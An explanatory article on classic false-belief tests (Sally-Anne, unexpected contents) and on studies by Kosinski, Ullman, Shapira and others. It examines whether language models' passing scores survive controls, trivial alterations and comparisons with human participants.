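# Altered theory-of-mind tests and whether language models understand intention

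## False-belief tests and how language models take them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then devised short stories to test whether children have it, and in recent years researchers have given those stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models pass many of these tests. But in 2023 a psychologist made a leading model fail by changing small details in the stories, and researchers have since disagreed about how much passing shows about a model's theory of mind.

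People explain an action by pairing a belief with a desire. The theory of mind entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of a woman searching her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief. If she wanted the phone but believed it was on the kitchen table, she would go to the kitchen, and if she had no use for the phone, she would leave the purse alone. People can also use the pairing to predict that someone who wants her phone and thinks it is in her purse will open the purse, wherever the phone actually is.

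Working back from an action to a state of mind is harder, because several pairs of belief and desire fit the same action (she may be after her keys). Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe one formal account, in which the observer has a model of how minds produce actions and inverts it by Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

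On this account, a state of mind explains an action well if it was fairly likely to begin with and would make the action likely. Other psychologists think people simulate the other person's decision, or perceive mental states more or less directly from visible cues.

Intention is the aim for which an agent acts, given what the agent believes. It differs from an accident and from a side effect that the agent merely foresees. A nurse who injects a patient from a mislabelled vial has made a terrible mistake if she trusted the label, but has committed murder if she knew what was in the vial and wanted the patient dead. Whether an act was harm, accident or deceit depends on what the agent believed and aimed at, so anyone who misjudges the belief will probably misjudge the act too.

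### Why the belief has to be false

A false-belief task is a story in which a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue, followed by a question about that belief or the action it leads to. Testing with a true belief proves little. Suppose an observer knows there is chocolate in a basket and correctly predicts that a hungry person entering the room will look there. The observer may have thought only about where the chocolate is, not about what the person believes. If the person wrongly thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard, an observer who considers only its real location will say "basket", while one who considers the person's belief will say "cupboard". *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces the idea of testing with a false belief to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper.

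Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first false-belief task for children in 1983. In their task, known as an unexpected-transfer task, someone moves an object while a character is away. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it in 1985 to give it to autistic children, and their version, the Sally-Anne test, became the standard one. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. The examiner asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) says that the examiner also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to distinguish a child who has misjudged Sally's belief from one who has lost track of the story.

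Wimmer and Perner told two transfer stories to children aged three to nine. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the correct place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds had failed to remember where the object was at first in only about a fifth of their errors.

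The next part of each story concerned the character's intentions. He now wanted either to mislead a rival about the object or to help a friend find it. He still thought the object was where he had left it, so to mislead the rival he would name the other place, where the object actually was, and tell the truth by mistake. Children who had answered the first question correctly also worked out what he would say to both the rival and the friend 85% of the time. Wimmer and Perner gave another group a story in which the children had to infer the deceptive plan from a conflict between two characters and a convenient remark by one of them. Children of four to five called the remark a lie 28% of the time, and children of five to six 94% of the time.

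The other common design is the unexpected-contents task, in which a container's label does not match what is inside. An experimenter shows a child a Smarties tube, opens it to reveal pencils instead of sweets, and asks what another person who has not looked inside will think it contains. Younger children tend to say pencils, even when asked what they themselves had thought before the tube was opened. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, checked whether such children had forgotten the facts, did not know what people normally expect, or had misunderstood the question. Younger three-year-olds still found false belief difficult when they remembered the facts and when the experimenters had tried to make the expectation and the question clearer.

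Children everywhere go through this change, typically in the preschool years, though somewhat sooner in some places. According to OECS, before the change they consistently say that the character will look where the object really is, so they are not guessing, and afterward they are consistently right. Some researchers claim that infants already understand false beliefs, but the findings conflict.

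Part of the difficulty may have nothing to do with beliefs. An auxiliary demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Bloom and German list some of the many in the Sally-Anne test: the child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Simpler versions lower the passing age by about six months to a year. In a version that doesn't involve beliefs, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this too, while older autistic children pass it and still fail the false-belief task. So the autistic children seem to have a specific problem with beliefs, but the Sally-Anne result alone doesn't show that three-year-olds do.

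### Putting the stories to a language model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An experimenter can therefore test it by giving it a story and the start of a sentence, then comparing the probabilities of possible next words, without asking it a question.

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested language models with both types of false-belief story. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and reads the label without looking inside. Kosinski then gave the model one of two unfinished sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and can see that it is full of something, which checks whether the model's completion matches the actual contents. In the second, Sam phones a friend to say she has just found a bag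 full of something, which checks whether the completion matches her false belief. He ran each sentence 1,000 times with the model's randomness turned up and counted the words it produced. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed the first sentence with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" every time.

Probabilities carry more information than a single answer. Kosinski fed GPT-4 the same story one sentence at a time. After the opening sentence, before the story mentions a label, GPT-4 had Sam tell her friend about popcorn in 98.8% of completions. Its answers shifted towards chocolate when the label appeared and settled there once the story made clear that Sam does not look inside. In a variant where Sam opens the bag and looks before reading the label, GPT-4 correctly had her report popcorn in 88.5% of completions, but she reported chocolate in the other 11.5%, which a single answer would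 most likely have hidden.

The probability a model gives to the correct answer depends on how the unfinished sentence is worded. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, reports two results from the first version of Kosinski's study, which used a GPT-3.5 model. Both came from the same story, and the correct answer was "chocolate" each time. The model gave that answer a probability of 99% when the sentence was about what Sam believes is in the bag, and 82% when it was about Sam's delight with her find and what she loves eating.

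Experimenters can also score a model by multiple choice, listing the possible answers and having the model pick one. They may ask it to write out its reasoning first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Shapira and colleagues compared these methods on SocialIQa, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. An older model, davinci-003, scored 55% by probability, 60% by multiple choice and 68% with a chain of thought. Writing out the reasoning lowered GPT-4's score on SocialIQa from 79% to 72%, but raised its score from 70% to 73% on ToMi, a set of machine-generated transfer stories. Differences this large can change which of two models looks better, so scores from studies with different methods cannot be compared directly.

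Letting the model answer freely and having people grade the answer is the method closest to an interview. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave each model each test in 15 separate chats, so that nothing carried over from one chat to the next, and graded the answers by the rules psychologists use for people. On the standard transfer stories, the models and the human participants all had perfect or near-perfect scores.

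Free answers also let an experimenter ask "why?", which may reveal a bad reason behind a right answer or a decent reason behind a wrong one, though the stated reason need not be what produced the answer, in models or in people. Strachan and colleagues did something similar by rewording a question. In one of their stories, a visitor, Lisa, calls her friend's curtains horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not make this clear, which counts as an error. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, so it had been able to make the inference but had not committed to it.

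The way a question is asked can thus be an auxiliary demand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used the same material to compare having a model produce an answer with having it choose between fixed answers, and asking it for a judgment with reading its probabilities. The first method in each pair is more demanding and gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. None of the material was a false-belief story, but the result presumably carries over. If so, a small model's failure in conversation is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than the same failure in its probabilities.

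Nearly all the results so far come from models that answered immediately unless prompted to think first. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before it answers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that this extra text improves performance on various tasks involving logic and relations. Tracking what each character knows seems to be such a task, so a reasoning model may pass a test that a 2023 model failed.

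### Shortcuts, controls and alterations

A shortcut is a surface regularity that gives the right answer on familiar items without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. False-belief stories allow several shortcuts. The character is always wrong, so the rule "say whatever is not true" always works. The rule "repeat the label" also works in the popcorn story. Hu and colleagues imagine a subtler case in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model says that Anne will look in the kitchen, but only because forks are usually in kitchens.

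Kosinski designed his final test to block these shortcuts. He had 40 new stories written, in case the classic ones were in the models' training data, and gave each a reversed version with the two contents or places swapped, which catches the fork shortcut. To catch models that always assume a false belief, he also added true-belief controls, which are closely matched stories in which the character knows the truth. In the three controls for the popcorn-bag story, Sam looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. With the reversals, each story had eight versions with two unfinished sentences each, and a model had to complete all 16 correctly to get credit for the story. A model that followed every plot perfectly but guessed the beliefs at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, and one that always assumed a false belief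 would have none.

The controls lowered scores considerably. Kosinski reports that GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the original stories, 60% after he revised them on reviewers' advice, and 20% once the controls counted. Much of its early success must have come from something other than keeping track of what Sam knew. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75% (90% on unexpected contents and 60% on unexpected transfer). Based on a meta-analysis of 178 studies of children, Kosinski puts 75% level with six-year-olds. The comparison is loose because studies of children seldom require 16 correct answers for one point, but this difference does not favour the model.

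Even so, a model could pass all eight versions by following a slightly longer rule. It could answer with the real contents if the character looks inside or hears the truth from someone, and with the label otherwise. To distinguish this rule from an understanding of belief, a test needs a story in which the character finds out in some other way. Ullman had already written such stories in early 2023, before Kosinski added his controls. In one, the bag is made of clear plastic, so the character can see the contents without opening it.

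A small change like this to a test story is called a trivial alteration because its author expects anyone with a theory of mind to handle it easily. The name is slightly misleading, since most of these alterations change the right answer. Ullman intends them to, though his statement that they "shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM" could suggest that the answer stays the same. Sam can see through clear plastic, so she should now believe that the bag holds popcorn, and a model that still says "chocolate" has missed the one fact that decides the question. Some alterations do leave the answer unchanged. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the bag is again transparent and the story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in it. Popcorn is still correct, though a reader may wonder why the story mentions smell.

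Altering a test can add auxiliary demands. The clear bag tests belief only in someone who knows what transparency is, and Kosinski compares it to an old intelligence-test item that underprivileged children failed because they did not know the word "regatta".

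## Altered stories that models failed, from eight examples to full test sets

The dispute over altered stories began with Kosinski's 2023 preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. It reported that text-davinci-003, then a new OpenAI model, had solved 93% of 40 false-belief stories, about as many as nine-year-old children solve. Kosinski and Ullman mostly call this model GPT-3.5, which is easy to confuse with GPT-3.5-turbo, a model released four months later. The predecessor of text-davinci-003, davinci-002, had solved 70%, and the smallest and oldest models had solved almost none. Kosinski saw no sign that anyone had built the ability in on purpose, and suggested that it had emerged as a byproduct of the models' improving language skills.

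### What the first study found

Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories, 20 of each type. The popcorn story uses the words "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so a model cannot get the answer by counting words. After the story, davinci-003 completed three sentences, starting fresh each time. One was about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and two were about her belief. The direct belief prompt began "She believes that the bag is full of". The indirect one described Sam as delighted with her find and ended "She loves eating".

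Kosinski added the indirect prompt because the word "believes" may reveal the answer. Writers seldom mention a belief unless it is false, so a model could learn to follow "believes" with whatever is untrue. The davinci-003 model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% after the direct prompt and 82% after the indirect one.

The main transfer story was about a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. davinci-003 gave "basket" a probability of 98% both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look. Kosinski then lengthened the story so that John also sees some of the moves. When Mark moved the cat to the box in front of John, the probability that John would look in the basket fell from 80% to 10%. It rose again when John put the cat back, and it stayed high when Mark moved the cat in John's absence. So davinci-003 was not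 simply naming the last place where John had put the cat. Its answers also depended on word order, since it solved just 11% of 10,000 versions of this story with the words shuffled.

To get credit for a story, a model had to complete all three sentences correctly in both the original and the reversed version. davinci-003 did this for every transfer story and for 85% of the contents stories. When Shapira and colleagues reran Kosinski's code, the model was clearly wrong on two transfer stories and gave the right answer in an unexpected form on a third. This lowered the overall score slightly, to 85% or 87.5%, depending on whether the third story counts as correct. The next version of Kosinski's preprint reported 90%. By any of these counts, davinci-003 usually gave the answers that a person who tracked the characters' beliefs would give on stories of this kind.

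### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman took the two stories that Kosinski had analysed most closely, the popcorn bag and the cat, and rewrote each in four ways. He tested the same model on them, with nearly the same prompts.

In the first bag story, the bag is made of clear plastic. In the next, the bag is opaque again but Sam cannot read, so she learns nothing from the label. In another, a friend tells Sam beforehand that the bag in the room contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, and Sam believes her friend. In the last, Sam fills the bag with popcorn herself, writes "chocolate" on a label, sticks it on the bag and then reads it.

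The cat stories follow a similar plan. In one, Ullman replaced the basket and the box with a glass chest and a clear plastic box, so John can see the cat when he comes home. In another, he changed "in" to "on", so the cat sits in plain view on top of the box. In the third, Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. The last keeps the events nearly the same, but both men come home, and Ullman asks where *Mark*, who moved the cat, thinks it is.

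| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability of the wrong answer, direct prompt | Probability of the wrong answer, indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear plastic bag | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend tells Sam what is inside | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| Glass chest and clear plastic box | chest | 94% | 90% |
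| Cat *on* the containers, not in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move | basket | 97% | 94% |
| Question about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

In the cat stories, the direct prompt is about where the man thinks the cat is, and the indirect prompt is about where he will look for it.

On the direct prompt, davinci-003 answered almost as if Ullman had changed nothing. Its results on the indirect prompt were more mixed. There, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 82% in the original popcorn story. That probability fell by four points when Sam couldn't read and by one point with the friend's advice, so the model made almost no use of either detail. It fell by 19 points when Sam had written the label herself and by 46 when the bag was clear plastic. With the clear bag, davinci-003 gave the correct answer, "popcorn", a probability of 58%.

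The clear bag is therefore the weakest of the eight examples. It is also evidence against Kosinski's defence that the model may not have understood transparency, because the clear plastic changed davinci-003's answer about what Sam loves eating. The 95% on the direct prompt is more likely explained by Kosinski's original worry that the word "believes" suggests a mistake. That does not explain the other alterations, where the model preferred the wrong answer on both prompts (though only narrowly in the question about where Mark will look).

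An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that the clear bag produced the wrong answer on the indirect prompt too. Ullman later traced this to a typo: he had put two spaces instead of one before the sentence in which Sam finds the bag, and with the extra space "chocolate" came out ahead at 53%. The correction removes one of the failures he reported, but it does little to help the case for theory of mind, because a single extra space had changed the probability of an answer about Sam's state of mind by 17 points, enough to reverse it. An experimenter who tries only one wording of each story can't tell whether the model's answer is stable or due to chance.

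Some of the altered stories are also less clear-cut than the word "trivial" suggests. If Sam can neither see into the bag nor read the label, she has no reason to think it holds either popcorn or chocolate, but the model still has to complete the sentence. Ullman allows for this by requiring only that she not believe the bag holds chocolate. In the story with the phone call, he kept the original line that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. That line is confusing after a call in which Mark told John what was about to happen, and a reader might take it to mean that John is unsure whether Mark went through with it. The glass chest story has a smaller problem, since John enters the room but the story doesn't mention him looking around. The errors persisted when Ullman added that John looks around carefully. They also persisted with opaque containers when the cat's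 tail was sticking out of the box.

Kosinski objected mainly to the sampling. Ullman had picked two of the 40 stories and written eight scenarios that the model failed, and nobody can tell from a few failures how common failures are. This objection has some merit, especially as Ullman did not list every variation he tried. He thinks clear failures should count for more than a good average, but neither he nor Kosinski could say from eight examples whether the model failed most altered stories or only the ones in the paper. Ullman deliberately did not supply a systematic set because he feared that a model could train on it and pass without anybody learning what it had understood.

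### From eight examples to 183 questions

Shapira and colleagues built such a set anyway, within about three months. They started from Kosinski's 40 stories and wrote up to four altered versions of each, following Ullman's types. For the contents stories they also wrote true-belief versions, in which the label is correct and the story mentions the other item for an unrelated reason, such as the character having come in to look for it. One researcher wrote the alterations and another checked them. The set has 183 questions, 110 on unexpected contents and 73 on unexpected transfer. The models answered by multiple choice after seeing one worked example from a different set of stories. The score for each type is an average over two questions about the character's belief.

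The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original transfer stories and 83.3% on versions in which someone tells the character about the move. It scored 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object, but 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when "in" was changed to "on".

A model guessing between two places would be right about half the time. GPT-4's score of zero most likely means that it kept giving the answer that would have been correct before the alteration. Shapira and colleagues generated the answers several times and got similar results. The sample is small, with 73 questions spread over five types of story, or about 15 for each, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a zero.

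Older models did better on these alterations. davinci-002, which was more than a year older than GPT-4, scored 66.7% with transparent containers, 71.4% with "on" and 93.8% on the question about the other person. Over the whole set, davinci-003 answered 79% of the questions correctly, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5-turbo 70%. When a model had to get every question about a story right, their scores fell to 61%, 57% and 42%. Always choosing the most frequent answer would have scored 32% on questions and 25% on stories. So between 2022 and 2023 the models improved on the classic stories and got worse at some of the altered ones. This trend covers only models from those two years. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models that reason before they answer are more robust.

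Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a newer model would do worse. The first is that people rarely write down the obvious, so text about beliefs is mostly about surprising or mistaken ones, and a model trained on it will tend to predict a mistake. In most of the altered stories the character is right, which is the kind of story people seldom write. The second is that developers train chatbots to follow instructions and be helpful, and a helpful reader assumes that every detail has a purpose. If the story mentions a "chocolate" label, such a reader would presume that the label matters, even when the bag is see-through.

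The answer format may also have lowered the scores of the newer models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which sometimes replied "none of the above" or "both" when they were supposed to pick an option. For a character who can neither see the contents nor read the label, "none of the above" is arguably the best answer. This could explain part of the large drop that Shapira and colleagues saw in both models on the stories with an unreadable label. The explanation fits less well for the story with the cat on top of the box, where one option is clearly right.

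The results for transparent containers in the contents stories are unclear, because Shapira and colleagues list them both among the cases that newer models handled better and among those where the same models scored substantially lower. Their account of the other variants is consistent. Nearly all models from davinci-002 onwards did well on the true-belief versions, and the newer ones did much worse than their predecessors when the character had written the label or could not read it.

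The strangest errors were on stories that ought to be easier than the originals. In one pair, Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B. In the false-belief version, Natalie leaves the room before the move, and ChatGPT correctly said that she would look in box A. In the true-belief version, both women stay in the room throughout, but ChatGPT again said that Natalie would look in box A, with the unsupported explanation that she had not witnessed the move. ChatGPT seems to have added her absence from the familiar plot of the Sally-Anne test, and Shapira and colleagues attribute the error to its exposure to that test.

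The models can't have a general habit of assuming that people are wrong. davinci-003 answered correctly when John watched Mark move the cat. On ToMi's machine-generated stories, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 70% overall but only 46% on the questions about false beliefs. ToMi's stories are stilted ("The boots is in the bathtub") and read little like the original test. Perhaps models lean more towards a false belief when a story closely resembles Sally-Anne, though nobody in this exchange tested that directly.

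### Sixteen prompts, all or nothing

Kosinski rewrote his study's false-belief stories on reviewers' advice before it appeared in the journal PNAS in late 2024, and some of the changes removed hints. The cat story no longer includes the line saying that John doesn't know what happened. He now comes home and wants to play with the cat. Both men close the lids, so the cat is definitely out of sight. In Sam's story, a prompt in which she phones a friend about her find replaced the one about what she loves eating.

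He also added the true-belief controls. In the three controls for the cat story, John watches the move, Mark phones him afterwards to say that the cat is now in the box, or Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket. The phone call is close to one of Ullman's alterations, so a version of that alteration became part of the standard test, though the clear containers and the reader who cannot read did not. GPT-4 passed all three controls for the cat story, assigning 100% probability to the right place.

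A model still had to answer every prompt correctly to earn credit for a story, but each story now had 16 prompts instead of six. GPT-4 now solved 75% of the stories, and davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20%. Davinci-002 solved 5%, down from an earlier 70% that had put it level with seven-year-olds. Davinci-003 had performed like a nine-year-old in the preprint but was below the average three-year-old in the published article. Some later papers cite other numbers. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* gives 35% for davinci-003 and 90% for GPT-4, which look like figures from an intermediate version.

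Part of davinci-003's fall comes from counting a story as solved only if the model answers all 16 prompts correctly, so the fall overstates how many of its answers had come from shortcuts. Suppose a model answers each prompt correctly with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. It then solves a story with probability *p*¹⁶. To solve 75% of the stories, as GPT-4 did, it needs *p* = 0.75^(1/16), or about 98.2% per prompt. To solve 20%, as davinci-003 did, it needs 0.20^(1/16), or about 90.4%. Under these assumptions, the 55-point gap between the two models corresponds to a gap of about eight points per prompt.

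The same calculation applies to each stage of the study. In the stage with rewritten stories but no controls, each story had two scenarios with two prompts each, for a total of four prompts.

| Model and stage | Prompts per story | Stories solved | Implied score per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-003, original stories | 6 | 90% | 98.3% |
| davinci-003, rewritten stories | 4 | 60% | 88.0% |
| davinci-003, rewritten stories with controls | 16 | 20% | 90.4% |
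| GPT-4, original stories | 6 | 95% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4, rewritten stories with controls | 16 | 75% | 98.2% |

Kosinski attributes most of davinci-003's fall to the controls, which lowered its score by 40 points, compared with 30 for the rewriting. But per prompt, the rewriting lowered accuracy by about ten points and the controls didn't lower it at all. A model that got 88% of prompts right, and found the controls as hard as the false-belief stories, would have dropped from 60% to 13% just because it had four times as many prompts to get right. davinci-003 dropped to 20%. Taken alone, its fall from 60% to 20% is therefore weak evidence that the controls exposed a shortcut.

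The assumption of independence is false, and the true figures could be some way higher or lower. Half of the 16 prompts only check whether the model has followed the plot. If it always gets those right, all the errors fall on the other eight, and the scores on questions about belief come out at 96.5% for GPT-4 and 81.8% for davinci-003. Shortcuts matter more. A model that always gave the label as Sam's belief would be right on 12 of the 16 prompts for the popcorn story but would never solve it. If davinci-003 tracked beliefs properly in a fifth of the stories and used a rule like that in the rest, it would also solve 20% of them, with about 80% of its prompts correct. The share of stories solved can't distinguish this from a model that tracks beliefs throughout but gets one prompt in ten wrong. The pattern of errors could distinguish them, and Kosinski has put all the models' responses online,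 so anyone can count how often a model failed a story only because of the controls.

A model's answers to questions about the same story can be far from independent. Shapira and colleagues turned 30 ToMi stories into sentences to complete, with six questions per story. davinci-003 always gave the object's real location correctly, and it named the original place correctly 96.6% of the time. On where a character would look, it was right 61.6% of the time. Each story had two such questions, presumably one for each of two characters. If the answers were independent, the model would have got all four of these questions right in about 37% of the stories. It did so in 20.6%, which is about as low as the separate scores allow. The scores imply that in about three-quarters of the stories it was right about one character and wrong about the other. A model would produce this pattern if it gave the same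 answer for both characters when only one had seen the object move. The best argument for all-or-nothing scoring, despite its harshness, is that it reveals a pattern that can't be seen in the 61.6% average.

GPT-4's overall score fell from 95% to 75% entirely because it did worse on the transfer stories. In the spring 2023 preprint, it solved every transfer story and 90% of the contents stories. In the published article, it still solved 90% of the contents stories but only 60% of the transfer stories. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in the meantime and Kosinski had changed the stories. But Shapira and colleagues, using different materials, had also found failures on transfer stories, including scores of zero.

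The wide range of models Kosinski tested makes one of his arguments less convincing. Scores on the contents stories and the transfer stories correlated at 0.98 across his 11 models, and he takes this as a sign that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, drives both. But the models ranged from GPT-1, which solved nothing, to GPT-4, and almost any two language tests would correlate strongly over such a range because better models do better at nearly everything.

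Kosinski graded strictly, which may have lowered the models' scores a little. If a model wrote that a detective believed a container held "valuable evidence", when the expected answers were bullets or pills, he counted it as an error and the model failed the whole story. He thinks follow-up questions would have raised the scores somewhat.

### The suspicion of training

A high score would mean less if developers had trained the model to pass. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS about Kosinski's article, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have probably trained or engineered newer models to solve such tasks, because the models improved so suddenly. They compare this with animal research, where psychologists try to rule out simple learned associations before they credit a chimpanzee with a theory of mind, and they want the same caution for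 language models.

They propose to test this with a transparent container. A model drilled on false-belief stories should attribute a false belief to the character in any similar story, even if the character can see inside the container. The idea comes from an experiment that used goggles to test whether chimpanzees can work out what a competitor sees. Ullman had published almost exactly this test two years earlier, and Shapira and colleagues had run it on GPT-4, but the letter cites neither.

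The letter's criterion seems too generous to the hypothesis of explicit training. By that criterion, GPT-4's score of zero on transparent transfer stories would already point to such training, as would the older davinci-002's better score. But descriptions of the Sally-Anne test are common in ordinary text, and a model that had read many of them could acquire the same bias without any developer intending it. The tendency to treat every detail as relevant would produce the same error for a different reason. A model that fails the transparent container story has probably relied on a familiar pattern, but the failure doesn't show how it learned that pattern.

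Shapira and colleagues had looked for more direct signs of training on test material. SocialIQa, a set of questions about everyday situations, has one public test set and one that its makers keep secret. A model that had memorised the public questions should do worse on the secret ones. Shapira and colleagues drew 11 random samples of 100 questions from each set and found no significant difference for GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. They call the result inconclusive, since a model could have been trained on similar questions but not these, and SocialIQa contains no false-belief stories of the Sally-Anne kind.

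Kosinski does not deny that the models had seen such stories. He argues that exposure is how the ability would arise, as it may in children, who also learn about minds partly from stories about people who are mistaken. But he denies that recall could be enough, because a remembered ending would fit the false-belief story and not its controls or reversals. This is a good answer to the charge that a model had memorised particular stories, but a weaker one to the charge that it had learned a template. Shapira and colleagues set two of his contents stories side by side, one about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" and one about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files", and they match almost phrase for phrase. Pang and colleagues accordingly ask for tasks with a radically different structure, not just new names and objects.

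## How people do on the same stories, and which inference the models miss

Neither Ullman nor Shapira and colleagues gave their altered stories to people. If people also fail a story, a model's failure on it doesn't show that the model lacks something people have. Strachan and colleagues tested people in November 2023, after a reviewer criticised the first draft of their paper.

The reviewer, a specialist in theory of mind, objected that all the new false-belief stories in Strachan and colleagues' draft followed the Sally-Anne plot. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024) includes a story the reviewer wrote with a different plot. Anna puts two concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth while she goes to the bathroom. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out but doesn't. She moves them to the front pocket only after Anna comes back. GPT-4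 answered that Anna would later check the side pocket. The reviewer guessed that the story would also fool developmental psychologists who had read too many Sally-Anne stories and were skimming. Strachan and colleagues replied that this was a reason to test people, since what people "ought to" find trivial may not be trivial.

### People fail two of the four alterations

Strachan and colleagues used three transfer stories: Ullman's story about the cat, one about a carton of orange juice and one about a grandmother's chocolate biscuits. They wrote each in a standard version and in four altered versions based on Ullman's: with transparent containers, with the object *on* the containers, with the move announced beforehand, and with a question about the person who moved the object. The 757 participants, recruited online, each read only one version of one story, so nobody could learn from one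 version how to handle another. About 50 people read each version of each story, and about 150 saw each type of alteration. The models answered each version of each story 15 times.

Strachan and colleagues report that people failed two of the four types of alteration. They chart the average scores without giving percentages, and write that people were "likely" to say the character would look where he had left the object. The table shows the results, using the cat story as the example.

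| Alteration | Where he thinks the cat is as he arrives | Where he thinks it is after looking around | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | old place | new place | failed | failed |
| Cat *on* the containers | old place | new place | failed | failed |
| Mark phones John about the move | new place | new place | passed | failed |
| Question about Mark, who moved the cat | new place | new place | passed | not among the reported failures |

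LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, did about as badly as the GPT models overall but consistently passed the question about Mark.

In a later paper, Ullman, Hu and Sosa acknowledge the human failures and concede that earlier work, including Ullman's own, had assumed people would pass. They add in a footnote that the models still did significantly worse than people, so one could summarize the same data as "neither is perfect" or as "people are better". They recommend measuring how people do on any new test before drawing conclusions from a model's score.

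### Where John will look, and when

Strachan and colleagues point out that in both alterations that people failed, John can learn where the cat is only after he has come back. In the two that people passed, the character already knows before he returns, either because Mark has told him or because the character is Mark.

Most versions of the cat story end with the question "When John comes back home, where will he look for the cat?" This could mean where he will look first, before he has noticed anything, or where he will look once he has seen the room. If people took it the first way, they would name the old place for the first two alterations and the new place for the other two, which is the pattern in the table. On that reading, people were right about John's beliefs but answered a slightly different question from the one the researchers were scoring.

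The wording encourages this reading. "Look for" suggests that John doesn't yet know where the cat is, since he wouldn't need to look for a cat he could see sitting on a box. In the version with transparent containers, as in Ullman's original, the story doesn't mention John looking around or noticing the cat. It then adds that he "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". This is strictly true even if he can see the cat in its new place, because he didn't see Mark move it, but a reader could easily take it as a hint that he is mistaken. In the version with "on", John does look around the room, so he should see the cat, but the question is about the earlier moment when he "comes back home". In the biscuit story, Grace *always* takes her biscuit from the same container when she visits, so a reader may also expect her to go there out of habit.

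The ambiguity is a good explanation of the human failures, but Strachan and colleagues did not test it. They asked only where John would look. Asking some people where he *thinks* the cat is, now that he has looked around, would have separated the two readings.

Careless reading is another possible explanation but fits the results less well, although people answering an online survey can easily miss the word "transparent". Someone who recognised the Sally-Anne plot and skimmed the rest would also have failed the version with the phone call, and the sentence in which John looks around the room is about as noticeable as the one in which Mark calls him.

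The phone call is the best of the four alterations for comparing models with people, because people passed it and both GPT models failed. But GPT-4 had mostly handled such messages well in Shapira and colleagues' tests, and it passed Kosinski's version of the phone call. Kosinski had Mark phone after the move and left out the line about what John doesn't know. Strachan and colleagues, like Ullman, had Mark phone before it and kept the line. GPT-4 may have taken that line to mean that John was unaware of the move, whereas people understood that he had heard about it on the phone. If so, GPT-4 could use what someone had told John but gave too much weight to a misleading sentence.

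Hu and colleagues found similar cues in the altered stories by Shapira and colleagues. In one, a computer engineer finds a hard drive that contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says "video files". Her boss tells her to ignore the label. The right answer is that she expects audio, but the word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that somebody will be confused. Hu and colleagues suspect that people who know they are taking a test are better than models at disregarding such hints.

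### Human scores on ordinary false-belief stories

People don't always score 100% on unaltered stories either. When Strachan and colleagues gave 51 people new stories with the standard plot, five made an error, typically by not naming a place precisely enough ("He'll look in the room").

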